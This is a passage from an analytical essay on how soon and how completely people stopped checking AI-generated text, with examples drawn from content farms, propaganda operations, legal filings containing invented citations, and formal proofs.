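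The dates give the claim little support. Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's refusals by spring 2023, and NewsGuard found its first 49 content farms at about the same time. But in June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers $5,000 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. The earliest well-known failures in propaganda, web publishing and law therefore came within a few months of each other, and general chatbots were already answering the public without review.

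The claim is stronger if it is about how completely people stopped checking. For more than a year, CopyCop's operators apparently published most of their articles without reading them, and some content farms produced far more than their owners could have read. In law, a lawyer who files something unread breaches a professional duty, and a court can punish it. The number of invented citations in the database doesn't show how often lawyers and litigants fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings they wrote with AI and checked properly. Charlotin himself doesn't think there are that many cases.

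Formal proofs are the clearest exception, because a program checks them better than people do. For uses without a good machine check, the harm an error would do to the publisher is a more useful guide to whether people check the output, although it doesn't explain the lawyers' carelessness and only partly explains the scammers' caution.

The available evidence also makes some uses look more careless than others. Investigators usually discover unchecked text because it contains a mistake, and a lawyer's opponent has a strong reason to look for one. Almost nobody examines a spam article or a generated slogan that closely. Courts also publish their decisions, while advertisers and propagandists rarely disclose how they review their text. A fair comparison would need records of how much time passed between generating and publishing each text, and whether anyone opened it in that time. Platforms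 and AI companies have some of these records, but not those of operators who run their own models.
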